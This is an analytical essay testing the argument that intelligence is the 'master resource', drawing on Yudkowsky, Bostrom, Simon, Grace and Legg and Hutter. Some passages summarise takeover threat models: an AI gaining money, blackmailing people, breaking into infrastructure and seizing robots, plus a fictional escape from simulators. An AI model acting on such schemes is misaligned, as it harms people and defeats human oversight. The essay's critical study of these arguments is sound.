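# The argument that intelligence is the master resource

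## Who says that intelligence produces every other resource

On one influential view, intelligence is the master resource, from which people or machines can obtain all the others. Advocates reason that human beings thought their way to farming, money, medicine, governments and nuclear weapons, so anyone who could think far better than everybody else could get such things too, even starting with none of them. A large enough lead in thinking would outweigh any lead in wealth or arms. The best known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for many years a professor at Oxford. Both make the argument because they worry about what a very capable machine might do, though most of their evidence concerns human beings.

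A *resource* is anything an agent (a person, a firm, a state, a machine with a goal) can use to reach its goals, such as money, tools, knowledge, allies or weapons. *Conversion* means using one resource to obtain another, at some rate and with some loss. A farmer who sells wheat to buy a tractor converts food into machinery and loses some of the value to the dealer's cut. *Intelligence* here means the ability to predict what will happen and to steer events toward a goal, and a *superintelligence* is a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain. Advocates claim that intelligence converts into every other resource and that it does so at a very good rate, and a reader can accept the first claim while doubting the second.

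### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Soares

In *The Power of Intelligence*, a short 2007 essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky makes the claim through a story set on the savanna some five million years ago. Predators have teeth and claws, their prey have shells, horns and venom, and the contest has gone on for so long without a winner that nobody watching would believe in an ultimate weapon. Yudkowsky then introduces our ancestors as the Squishy Things, soft animals with no armour, claws or poison. An imaginary observer considers what they would need to become dangerous. They would need steel to cut stone, but their bodies cannot excrete it. Their bodies cannot get hot enough to melt metal, and their fingers are too big to manipulate DNA. Evolving flight between continents would take at least ten million years, if it were possible at all. The observer's reasoning is sensible if animals can gain abilities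 only by growing them, as they always had, but the descendants of the Squishy Things built tools and left footprints on the Moon.

Halfway through, Yudkowsky applies the story to artificial intelligence, asking the reader to explain again why an AI could do nothing interesting over the internet until a programmer builds it a robot body. In the rest of the essay, he replies to people who think of intelligence as book-learning, arguing that guns, money and charm all came out of brains. He also guesses at why people resist the idea so strongly. They can picture a trip to the Moon, a cure for smallpox or a computer factory, but a single trick that produces all of them sounds absurd, even though their own brains can do it.

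The story is a counterexample to the inference from "it has no tools" to "it will never have any power", and one counterexample is enough to refute it. But the story doesn't show how efficiently intelligence can be turned into other resources. The Squishy Things took millions of years. There were a great many of them, they had hands, and each generation started from what the previous one had learned, so the individual brain may deserve only part of the credit. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have worked this out. He grants that science may not yet agree on how intelligence produces power, but says that it does.

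Bostrom (2009) made the same point as a claim about bottlenecks, in answer to the website Edge's annual question to scholars. He wrote that every invention and theory has had to pass through the human intellect, so human brain power is arguably the chief limit on how fast civilisation develops. He defines intelligence broadly, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom, and lists the scientific journal, anonymous peer review and the patent system among the ways a society can raise its collective intelligence. This breadth makes the claim easier to accept but harder to test, because Bostrom already treats some of the institutions a critic might credit instead of brains as ways of raising intelligence.

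His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its standard form. Chapter 6 opens with the claim that humans owe their dominant position to a slightly expanded set of mental faculties compared with other animals, as Katja Grace reports in *Superintelligence 8*, her notes on the chapter for an online reading group. The word "slightly" matters a good deal. If a small difference in brains separates the species that runs the planet from the species that live on it by permission, a large difference ought to do far more, and Bostrom draws the comparison himself: the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and the fate of people could come to depend on a machine in the same way. (The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, denies that power grows with brains in this regular fashion.)

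A less famous passage later in the chapter states the claim in its purest form. Bostrom imagines a *wise singleton*, an agent with no opponents or internal conflicts that is patient and careful about anything that might wipe it out. He thinks present human intelligence would be enough for such an agent to eventually take over much of the universe within its reach, as would some sets of skills that are strong only in a few narrow areas. But a newcomer to a crowded planet can't count on having no opponents, and Bostrom sets the bar much higher for a contest with rivals. He calls an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. People who cite the chapter for the idea that "a smarter machine wins" tend to need the claim about beating rivals, which is harder to establish.

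Yudkowsky returned to the theme with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), whose first chapter is titled "Humanity's Special Power". They identify that power as intelligence and argue that a greater intelligence would take humanity's place. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the book's companion website, adds a way of thinking about the rate at which intelligence can substitute for other resources, which the earlier texts lack. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, will probably beat you even if he starts without one of his rooks, unless you are a chess master. On this account, being smarter at chess means being able to win with fewer resources, and the wider the gap in skill, the more pieces Carlsen has to give up to make the game roughly even.

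The chess example illustrates the argument well, but it also shows a limit. The description implies that some material handicap would make the game even, and that Carlsen would lose with a larger one. Intelligence can therefore make up for a large but finite disadvantage in material, and the interesting question is how large. Chess also has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. Yudkowsky and Soares do accept limits outside chess. They write that visitors from a civilisation thousands of years ahead of ours still could not state the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. But we could not predict the direction of their error, because any correction that occurs to us would have occurred to them.

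### Good and Simon

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a MIRI paper by Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and others, traces part of this argument to the statistician I. J. Good. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens by saying that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind, and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

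Good's sentence goes on to add the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to explain to people how they can keep control of it. Later writers often cut this condition, which makes Good sound as if he were announcing the end of all human problems. History of Information, a website on the history of computing, ends the quotation with a full stop after "make", and a book extract that Gizmodo published ends it with three dots. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by the ethicists Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, prints the whole sentence.

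The step from "ultraintelligent" to "last invention" is partly true by definition. Bostrom acknowledges in his piece for Edge that a superintelligence would, by definition, be much better at inventing than we are. The definition does not guarantee the empirical claim that it would produce inventions quickly, without laboratories, raw materials or a run of failed prototypes.

The phrase "master resource" comes from Julian Simon, who used it for energy, not intelligence. Simon was an American economist who spent much of his career arguing against the fear that a growing population would use up the planet. In *When Will We Run Out of Oil?*, the energy chapter of his best-known book, he argued that making any other natural resource requires energy, and that with enough energy people can make all the others. Cheap enough power would turn seawater into fresh water and deserts into farmland, and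 it would let miners extract raw materials from the sea. Without power, the whole economy would stop. The phrase was already in the book's first edition, published in 1981, according to MasterResource, a free-market energy blog that took its name from Simon.

Simon ranked human minds higher and called them the "ultimate resource", the phrase he used as his book's title. Erich Zimmermann, an economist of natural resources, had expressed a similar idea in 1951, when he wrote that knowledge is "the mother of all other resources", a line that MasterResource also quotes. A standard example is petroleum, which was not a resource until somebody worked out how to use it. In the conclusion of *The Ultimate Resource*, Simon uses prices to measure scarcity. He says that raw materials have become less scarce over the long run, and that human beings are the one important resource becoming scarcer, since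 wages keep rising almost everywhere even as the population grows.

Simon makes an awkward ancestor for Yudkowsky and Bostrom, for two reasons. He counted heads. More people means more ideas, and since one person's idea helps many others, a larger population ends up richer; nothing in this requires anyone to be cleverer than before. Yudkowsky and Bostrom are talking mainly about the level of ability. (The distance shrinks with machines, which can copy themselves. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a machine on the level of a "moderately genius human" would outcompete people, through copies, speed and freedom from rest.)

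Simon also denied that minds are enough. He wrote that talented people need an incentive to invent and protection for what they make, so the political and economic system is the crucial influence on how fast a country develops. He pointed to North and South Korea, East and West Germany, and China and Taiwan, pairs that began with much the same people and culture but developed at very different rates. Minds therefore meet only one of his two tests for a master resource, because every other resource needs them but a sufficient supply of them does not ensure a supply of the rest. Advocates of the argument about AI can reply that a superintelligence would see the problem with a bad system and find a way around it. That may be true, but Simon's pairs are not evidence for it.

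### Hassabis and the hopeful version

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs it inside Google, draws an optimistic conclusion from a similar starting point. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduced and published, he recalled the business plan he took to investors in 2010, which was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The investors were confused, but Hassabis says he meant it literally. The first step was to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that can learn to do almost anything a human mind can do, and the second was to use it on the big open questions in science and medicine. He now expects the second step to reach well beyond science.

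Hassabis's best evidence is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Half a century of laboratory work had produced about 150,000 known structures. AlphaFold predicts one in seconds, and DeepMind gave away its predictions for some 200 million proteins. It is hard to find a clearer case of a machine's predictions becoming useful to other people. But AlphaFold is a specialist system, and Hassabis started on it in 2016, long before he could claim to have finished step one, so its success is better evidence about prediction in one field than about general intelligence. It also depended on those 150,000 structures, which DeepMind used as training data, and Hassabis gives this as one of his reasons for giving the results away. DeepMind needed money just as much. In its early days, its first game-playing program could not win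 a single point at Pong for what felt to Hassabis like six months, while the company used up the couple of million dollars it had raised.

### The machine with no money, body or army

In the debate about AI, the claim mainly serves to answer the objection that an AI's intelligence shouldn't worry anyone, because an AI is a program running on somebody else's computer, with no property, hands or soldiers. The reply is that intelligence can be used to get all of these. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a machine might acquire money and pay people to act for it, or steal secrets and blackmail them, then break into the computers that control infrastructure, and eventually take control of machinery and robots. Their real-life example is Truth Terminal, an AI account on X that asked its followers for funds to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency.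 This shows that people will give money to a program, but not whether they gave it because the program was clever or because it was a novelty.

This machine's situation differs from that of the Squishy Things in ways that both help and hurt the argument. A machine today would find banks, factories and computer networks already working, while early humans had none of these. But their owners want to keep them and have passwords and police to protect them, whereas nobody was trying to stop early humans from taking stone and fire.

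Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only what a superintelligence *could* do. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument on the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's website, pairs the claim about resources with a separate thesis, that cognitive ability does not determine what an intelligent system wants. Bostrom needs both to reach his conclusion about human extinction. The map describes the machine as having "the cognitive and physical means" to take control of any resource on Earth. A sceptic about machines without bodies would ask how it acquired the physical means.

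## The argument in five premises, and five meanings of "master"

Whether a machine could think its way to physical means is only one of the things that advocates have to establish. Laid out step by step, their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. *Origin.* Human technology, wealth, institutions and weapons came from thinking.
2. *Unity.* One general capacity, intelligence, produced all of them.
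3. *Conversion.* A single agent with enough intelligence can obtain the other resources from a small start.
4. *Continuation.* Intelligence above the human level keeps yielding more.
5. *Priority.* A large enough lead in intelligence beats larger holdings of everything else.

Conclusion: intelligence outranks every material resource.

No source sets out the argument in exactly this form. Yudkowsky combines Origin and Unity in the tale of the Squishy Things, and the map of Bostrom's book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, states Conversion in one line. The closest to a full list is in Benthall's (2017) critique, *Don't Fear the Reaper*, which breaks Bostrom's reasoning into numbered propositions. The first is close to Priority: a system with enough intelligence relative to its rivals will gain a "decisive strategic advantage" and determine the fate of the world. Benthall accepts this provisionally,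 saying its nuances are beyond the scope of his paper, and argues instead that a machine would struggle to raise its own intelligence very fast by rewriting itself.

The premises concern different things, so evidence for one may not be evidence for another. Origin and Unity describe the past of a whole species. They depend on the history of particular achievements (see the section on smallpox, the Moon landing and the atomic bomb) and on how broadly a person defines "intelligence" (see the section on what the word has to mean). Conversion is about one agent (see the section on how thinking turns into money and force). Continuation is about minds nobody has observed. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning what a mind gains by working on its own improvement, the key issue in whether Good's explosion happens. The section on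 when more intelligence stops yielding more covers the limits.

The conclusion nearly restates Priority, and the other four premises are reasons to believe Priority, though they don't prove it. An agent might be able to turn thought into everything else, and keep benefiting from each gain in intelligence, but still lose to a neighbour with tanks who attacks before the conversion is finished. A lead in intelligence also doesn't necessarily bring control by itself. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk? (2022)* calls the argument from human dominance "suggestive, but far from airtight", and notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

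Priority is easily confused with a more ordinary claim about head starts. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival, distinguishes the two using a pair of rivals called Charlotte and David. In the head-start claim, Charlotte has more overall control than David now, so she will have an even larger share later. In Priority, Charlotte is only cleverer and David has more of everything else, but she still overtakes him. Grace questions both claims, and says she knows of no reason to think that a difference in intelligence eventually outweighs any difference in other starting resources.

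### What a "master" resource might be

*Keep the Future Human (2023)* traces the race to build superhuman AI to the idea that "intelligence = power". That formula doesn't specify what sort of power, and neither does the word "master". Calling something the master resource could mean that the other resources came from it, that nobody can get them without it, that its owner can turn it into any of them, that the next hour or dollar is best spent on getting more of it, or that whoever has more of it wins. Four familiar resources show how much these meanings differ.

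| Meaning of "master" | Oxygen | Money | Energy | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical origin | No; other animals had it too | No; a late invention | Partly; it drove every process, in other species as well | Yes |
| Necessary input | Yes | No; people also barter, conscript and steal | Yes | Yes, so far |
| Convertible into every other resource | No; hardly anyone pays for air | Nearly, where things are for sale | Only with equipment and know-how | Slowly, through wages |
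| Best use of the next unit of effort | For a diver with an empty tank | When a good project lacks funds | During blackouts | At harvest |
| Decisive in a contest | No; both sides have it | Helps | Helps | Helps |

A necessary input settles a contest only when one side can run short of it. Armies need oxygen, but it doesn't determine which one wins, because both have enough. Intelligence is necessary in the everyday sense that nobody can run a state or a factory without thinking. But every state and factory has people who think, so we can't tell from this who will come out ahead.

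Oxygen is also a reason to read Origin carefully. Nobody could have built a steam engine without breathing, so if "came from" just meant "would not exist without", steam engines came from oxygen. Advocates must mean that intelligence made the difference, since mice breathed the same air and did not build steam engines. That reading is reasonable, but it makes Origin a comparison between species, and such comparisons have their own problems (see the section on human dominance over other animals).

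Labour is a problem for any inference from Origin to Conversion. Every rifle required someone to dig the ore and someone to forge the barrel, so labour has about as good a claim as intelligence to be the source of human wealth. Yet nobody infers that the hardest worker alive could start with little and obtain everything else. Origin is about all the work people have ever done, which doesn't determine what one person can get for their work today. The same gap exists for intelligence, since a great many people have no money even though every human being has roughly the kind of brain that invented it.

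Money, by contrast, comes closest to being convertible into everything, but farming and weapons are older than money, and people can manage without it. Its convertibility also doesn't make it decisive, because a rich country needs time and a willing seller to turn its money into an army.

Simon's case for energy in *When Will We Run Out of Oil?* combined two of the meanings, necessary input and convertibility, and the evidence for the first is much better. Besides energy, the cheap fresh water he hoped for requires a desalination plant and someone who knows how to run it. Economists call these *complements*, inputs that another input needs in order to produce anything. Intelligence has complements too, so it would be a master resource in a weaker sense than advocates usually mean.

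In the most modest sense, the master resource is the one on which the next unit of effort is best spent. Each of the four resources qualifies at some time, but none always does, because the answer depends on what is scarce. A government with hundreds of good physicists and no uranium, for example, would gain more from looking for uranium than from hiring another physicist. Bostrom's remark that brain power is arguably the chief limit on civilisation is a claim of this kind, so it could be true now and false later.

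### The gun, the money and the charm

Yudkowsky moves between these meanings without warning when he replies to sceptics. In his essay for MIRI, he answers three objections. To "It takes more than intelligence to succeed professionally", he replies that charisma also comes from the brain. To "Intelligence is no match for a gun", he replies that people had to invent guns. When sceptics ask where an AI would get money, he replies that humans had to create money in the first place.

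The gun objection is about who wins when a clever unarmed person meets an armed one, but Yudkowsky's reply is about where guns come from. Chemists, miners, smiths and others developed the gun over centuries by improving one another's designs. None of them takes part in the confrontation, and the person holding the gun need not understand any of the chemistry. In this respect the example even counts against Priority, because whoever owns an object benefits from the work clever people put into it. Grace makes a similar observation about factories, whose owners use the intellectual work of the people who built them and may never have that information in any explicit form.

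Yudkowsky's own account of money raises a difficulty for the argument. He writes that the human species imagined money into existence, that it exists because we go on believing in it, and that bees won't sell you honey for an electronic transfer. A lone newcomer can't create money this way, because money that only one agent believes in buys nothing. It has to earn, ask for or steal money that other people already accept, and its chances depend on how those people treat it. Grace thinks it quite plausible that AI systems would generally receive no wages, because people would own them and they wouldn't need wages as a motive. If so, an AI system could do a great deal of valuable thinking and still have no money of its own.

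Charisma, by contrast, is in the brain, but so are fear, hunger and a taste for music. Being in the brain doesn't show that charm and a gift for algebra come from one capacity, which is what Unity requires.

Yudkowsky's replies do work against the people he wrote them for, who take intelligence to mean book-learning. Thinking can produce guns and money, since our species once had neither and now has both. That supports Origin, but it doesn't establish Conversion, which is about one agent, because many minds made the guns and money over many generations.

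### From a species to one agent

Grace illustrates the size of this gap by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can get drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Grace allows that much of Bob's power came from intelligence, but it was the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Even today, someone twice as smart as everyone else doesn't get technology that is twice as good, but a larger share of the technology that anyone can buy. She also estimates that if a hundred thousand people working for a few years sometimes produce a fantastic new weapon, then expecting a better one from an entity somewhat smarter than a person is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

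That factor is right for work that people can divide among themselves. One of Grace's footnotes describes another kind. If the hardest mathematics problem that any human can solve is at level nine, a society of millions is also stuck at nine, because adding more people who can't solve a ten doesn't help. The first machine to solve a ten would surpass all of humanity while only mildly surpassing its best mathematician. The plausibility of Conversion depends a good deal on whether getting power is more like proving a theorem or building a bomb, and most of the examples advocates cite are closer to building a bomb.

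The best repair is to raise the requirement, since a strong enough agent could do alone what many people did together. Grace, writing from the sceptic's side, says the fruits of greater intelligence probably won't look like the accomplishments of a society unless the agent is itself "a society-scale entity". Yudkowsky seems to picture such an agent. In his story *That Alien Message*, statisticians, cryptographers, physicists and computer scientists all work on a mysterious signal. In *That Alien Message The Animation*, a later adaptation with the same plot, the senders turn out to be less intelligent aliens who are running our world as a simulation. Over millions of subjective years, humanity studies them, exploits weaknesses in their systems and escapes. The humans are to the aliens what a superintelligence would be to us, and they are an entire civilisation with a very long time to think.

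I think this is the version of Conversion worth arguing about, but it requires a lot more than a very clever machine.

According to Grace, AI systems slightly more capable in total than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. She also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at drawing on humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating with one another, so they may be better placed if the argument considers a society instead of a lone genius.

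Even a society-scale mind has to get its first resources somehow if it owns nothing. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (2017)* models a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, a stock example of a harmless aim that ends with the machine taking everything. In the model, the machine has to spend resources to develop the ability to seize more, an ability that writers who tell this story usually assume it has. It must also take enough from weaker humans before it can take anything from strong ones. On this account, starting with few resources is a handicap, and the early steps, when the machine has least to spend, matter a great deal.

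### Bridge hands and poker games

*Fungibility* is how easily an owner can convert a resource into other things, and into how many. *Power analysis* (Guzzini, 2010) defines a good as fungible in the strict sense if another of the same kind can freely replace it without loss of value, as one banknote replaces another. Political scientists use the word more loosely, for exchange between different kinds of resource, such as military and economic strength. They have argued for decades about whether power works like money.

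David Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), warned that a power resource useful in one setting may be useless in another. He wanted to explain why strong countries so often fail to get their way, as the United States recently had in Vietnam. He thought the strong side more often had "a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker", whereas a common explanation was that it had played good cards badly. Planes loaded with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack but be no help in a short-notice rescue of the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea seized in 1968. A resource can even become a liability, since a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatens voters with a nuclear attack is certain to lose.

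This gives Yudkowsky a better answer to the remark about the gun than the one he chose. As Guzzini explains, a gun gives its holder no power over somebody who would rather die than obey, so its value depends on the person it is pointed at. But the point applies to every resource, and advocates would have to explain why intelligence is an exception.

Proponents can reply that intelligence is the skill of noticing that the game is poker and going off to find better cards, so it is a different sort of thing from the cards. This is probably the strongest reason to expect it to be more fungible than tanks. Baldwin's own ranking of resources helps them a little. He puts time and information near the top, together with money and a reputation for credible threats and promises, and an intelligent agent should be good at saving time and gathering information. But he also holds that no political resource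 comes close to money in fungibility, and he counts skill as one more resource. Skill can't rescue some positions. If a bully threatens to beat a masochist, the threat fails however well the bully delivers it. A cleverer bully would see this and drop the threat, but would then need something else that the masochist wanted.

Baldwin proposed that analysts begin by assuming that each resource works only in particular situations, and relax that assumption as they find evidence of fungibility. Robert Art, whose view Guzzini reports, objects that state leaders can sometimes roughly gauge one another's overall strength. For intelligence, though, Baldwin's rule seems fair, because the breadth of human achievement is evidence about the species, while Conversion requires evidence about single agents.

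Baldwin also complained that any defeat can be explained by saying the strong side played badly. Guzzini writes that the trouble with this kind of analysis is that "it cannot go wrong". Advocates of the master resource run the same risk. If intelligence is the ability to steer events toward a goal, they can always say that a clever loser was not clever enough, and Priority would then be true whatever happened. To test Priority, they need to measure intelligence before the contest starts.

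## What "intelligence" has to mean

Anyone who wants to measure intelligence before a contest must first decide what counts as intelligence. People who argue about whether intelligence is the master resource use the word in at least four senses. It can mean what IQ tests measure, everything useful that a brain does, success across a wide range of environments, or skill at prediction and steering. Four cases help distinguish these senses: a chess program that beats every human player, the stock market, a demagogue who does badly on tests but can win over a crowd, and an heir to a fortune.

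### IQ tests and the whole brain

The psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, using thirty short tasks such as naming parts of the body and counting coins. Legg and Hutter (2007) review such tests in *Universal Intelligence* before proposing a definition of intelligence for machines. They rank the modern versions among the most reliable tests in psychology and consider them good predictors of academic performance. People who do well at one kind of mental task also tend to do well at others, and psychologists call the general ability behind this pattern *g*.

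An IQ score only places a person relative to other people. Modern tests set the average at 100 and, in the United States, the standard deviation at 15. An IQ of 1,000 would therefore be sixty standard deviations above the average, where there is nobody to compare with, so IQ points can't usefully describe a machine far more intelligent than any human.

Yudkowsky's reply about charisma points to a much broader sense, in which intelligence is more or less whatever brains do, including charm and courage. Some psychologists also favor a broad sense. Robert Sternberg, whom Legg and Hutter quote, defines "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever you want in life. But brains also produce panic and laziness, so advocates of the first sense have to limit it to the useful things brains do, and it's hard to say which those are without looking at who succeeded.

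### A formula for any agent

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit a person, a fly or a robot equally well. They looked for what many existing definitions had in common and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their framework, an agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a reward from its environment. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps them. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, but if they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

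They then turn the definition into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, treated as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, such as the coin game, and $E$ is the set of all environments whose rules a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
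- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.
- $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the agent's score, the sum of all the weighted rewards.

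The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Almost everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a longer formula that also fits those numbers but makes the next one 58, and people who set IQ tests would mark that answer wrong.

The formula is useful for the master-resource argument because all agents face the same environments and can choose from the same actions. A fortune would be part of the environment, not the agent, so the score compares agents that start with the same resources.

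But the weights are open to objection. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of tying intelligence to good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the few at or below 100 bits determine almost all of the score.

The complexity of an environment also depends on the programming language used to describe it. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, and Legg and Hutter expected this to make little difference for very intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that it can greatly change which agents score well. Their proof works for any policy that a computer can follow, such as always pressing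 the same button. Some world behaves normally as long as the agent presses that button, but never rewards it again after it presses another. A language that describes this world very briefly gives it a very large weight, so the agent that always presses the same button scores close to the maximum. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score under the original weights, can score close to the minimum. Nobody would choose such a language in practice, but Leike and Hutter saw no way yet to settle which language is the right one.

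There is also no general way to calculate $K$, so the formula defines intelligence but is not a test of it. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by what it does. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the companion website to their 2025 book, compares it to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but each turns some other form of energy into motion. Likewise, anything is intelligent to the extent that it predicts and steers, whatever it is made of.

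They argue that there is roughly one good way to score predictions. Suppose a forecaster believes that tomorrow's sky has an 80% chance of being blue and a 20% chance of being grey. A simple scheme awards points equal to the probability she gave to what happened. If she reports her real belief, she earns 0.8 on blue days and 0.2 on grey days, which averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The website gives 0.64, which leaves out the points for grey days.) If she claims to be certain of blue, she earns 1 on blue days and nothing on grey days, which averages 0.8, so the scheme rewards her for exaggerating.

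Scoring her by the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive. All the scores are zero or below, and higher is better:

| Stated chance of blue | Score if blue | Score if grey | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.59 |
| 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.50 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −0.93 |
| 100% | 0 | Minus infinity | Minus infinity |

Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who believes there is an 80% chance of a blue day does best by reporting 80%. Other scoring rules also reward honesty, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that only with the logarithm does the total score not depend on how the questions are divided up. If she also gives a 90% chance that a blue day will be dry, and the day is blue and dry, her scores for "blue" and "dry" add up to −0.33, the same as if she had put 72% on "blue and dry". Since there is one reality to check predictions against, two minds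 with the same information should come to agree as they get better at predicting.

Steering can't have such a neutral score, because how well someone steers depends on where they want to end up. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and ends up with pineapple, she has steered badly, but Bob, who likes pineapple, has steered well with the same result. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Roughly, it holds that any agent that pursues its goals efficiently behaves as if it had probabilities and a *utility function*, a measure of how much it values each outcome. Evidence can show that the probabilities were wrong, but not that the utility function was. They add in a footnote that some steering skills may be objectively good, since a driving instructor can teach people without knowing where they will want to go.

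We can compare drivers fairly by giving them the same destination and the same car, and chess ratings work in much the same way. But an overall score for steering would need a list of destinations and a weight for each, which brings back the difficulty that Leike and Hutter found in the formula. It would also need equal cars, because someone with a helicopter will reach more places than a better driver with a bicycle, so a score based only on arrivals would partly measure what people owned.

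### How the senses treat the four cases

| | IQ tests | Whole brain | Legg and Hutter | Prediction and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Very low | Superhuman, but only at chess |
| Stock market | Doesn't apply | Only through the traders' brains | Probably very low | Predicts prices very well; steers nothing |
| Demagogue | Low | High | Unclear; charm counts for little | High with crowds |
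| Heir | Could be anything | Could be anything | Could be anything; the fortune doesn't count | Could be anything, but looks high if we judge by wealth |

Legg and Hutter score Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple program that only records which actions have led to reward. The simple program can learn a little in almost any environment, whereas Deep Blue can do nothing outside chess. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, use Stockfish, a modern chess program, as an example of excellent steering in a narrow domain. Under their definition we have to specify an ability's breadth separately, while Legg and Hutter build breadth into the score.

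For Yudkowsky and Soares, intelligence includes both predicting and steering, and the stock market only predicts. They argue that hardly anyone can predict most share prices better than the market. Warren Buffett made twelve billion dollars in six years by betting on Bank of America, but he was right about one company among thousands. The market doesn't steer because it has no target for a share price such as Microsoft's.

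Oddly, the formula would give a demagogue almost no credit for his talent for handling crowds. A world that contains a crowd of human beings would take an enormously long program to describe, so its weight would be close to zero. Legg and Hutter wonder whether human beings would do much better than some machine-learning algorithms. Yudkowsky insists that charm is part of intelligence, but this formula would not support that claim.

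Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference between luck and good judgement with a man who lays twenty \$10 notes on a table and asks about each one, "Yes or No?" Whoever says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible person is saying yes, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dim person who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive through "dumb luck". For Legg and Hutter, intelligence is choosing what is most likely to work given what one knows, even if the choice turns out badly.

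### A claim that could turn out false

If intelligence means what IQ tests measure, the claim that it brings power could be false and is worth testing, but the evidence is mixed (see the section on whether more intelligent people gain more wealth and power). If intelligence means everything useful that brains do, or steering as judged by results, the claim risks being true by definition, as the earlier example of the clever loser shows. Legg and Hutter notice the same danger in tests for animals, writing that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if survival or the number of offspring were the measure.

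*The Futility of Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer using the name XiXiDu, makes a related complaint, that the word names an ability without explaining anything. The post offers two exercises. In the first, the reader takes a sentence about an AI that conquers the world because its superhuman intelligence lets it invent nanotechnology, deletes the mention of intelligence so that the AI simply conquers the world by inventing nanotechnology, and checks whether anything has been lost. In the second, the reader replaces "intelligence" with "magic". XiXiDu argues that the sentences convey exactly as much as before, because neither word gives any detail of how the machine would do it.

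One commenter replied that "the cheetah won because it was fast" does explain something. It rules out a head start and lazy rivals, even though it leaves out the cheetah's muscles. Likewise, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" rules out larger numbers, better weapons and luck. This seems right, but it only works if we can tell a clever general from a lucky one. Another commenter pointed out that one in sixteen equally competent generals will win four even battles in a row by chance. A third put the probability of skill after four wins at 93%, assuming skill and luck were equally likely at the start. If instead only one general in a hundred is good enough to win every time, the probability of skill after four wins is only about 14%.

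The third commenter also suggested looking at the general's grades at West Point and how well he played chess and wargames. This avoids the dilemma because it measures intelligence independently of the success it is supposed to explain. Advocates already have one such example in chess. Magnus Carlsen earned his rating in games that began with equal pieces, so a win after giving up a rook is evidence that skill can make up for a shortage of material. To support Conversion and Priority, they would need a similar example outside chess, in which people earn a score with equal resources and then compete with unequal ones. The score should also distinguish working things out from learning them from others, which may be a separate ability (see the section on human dominance over other animals).

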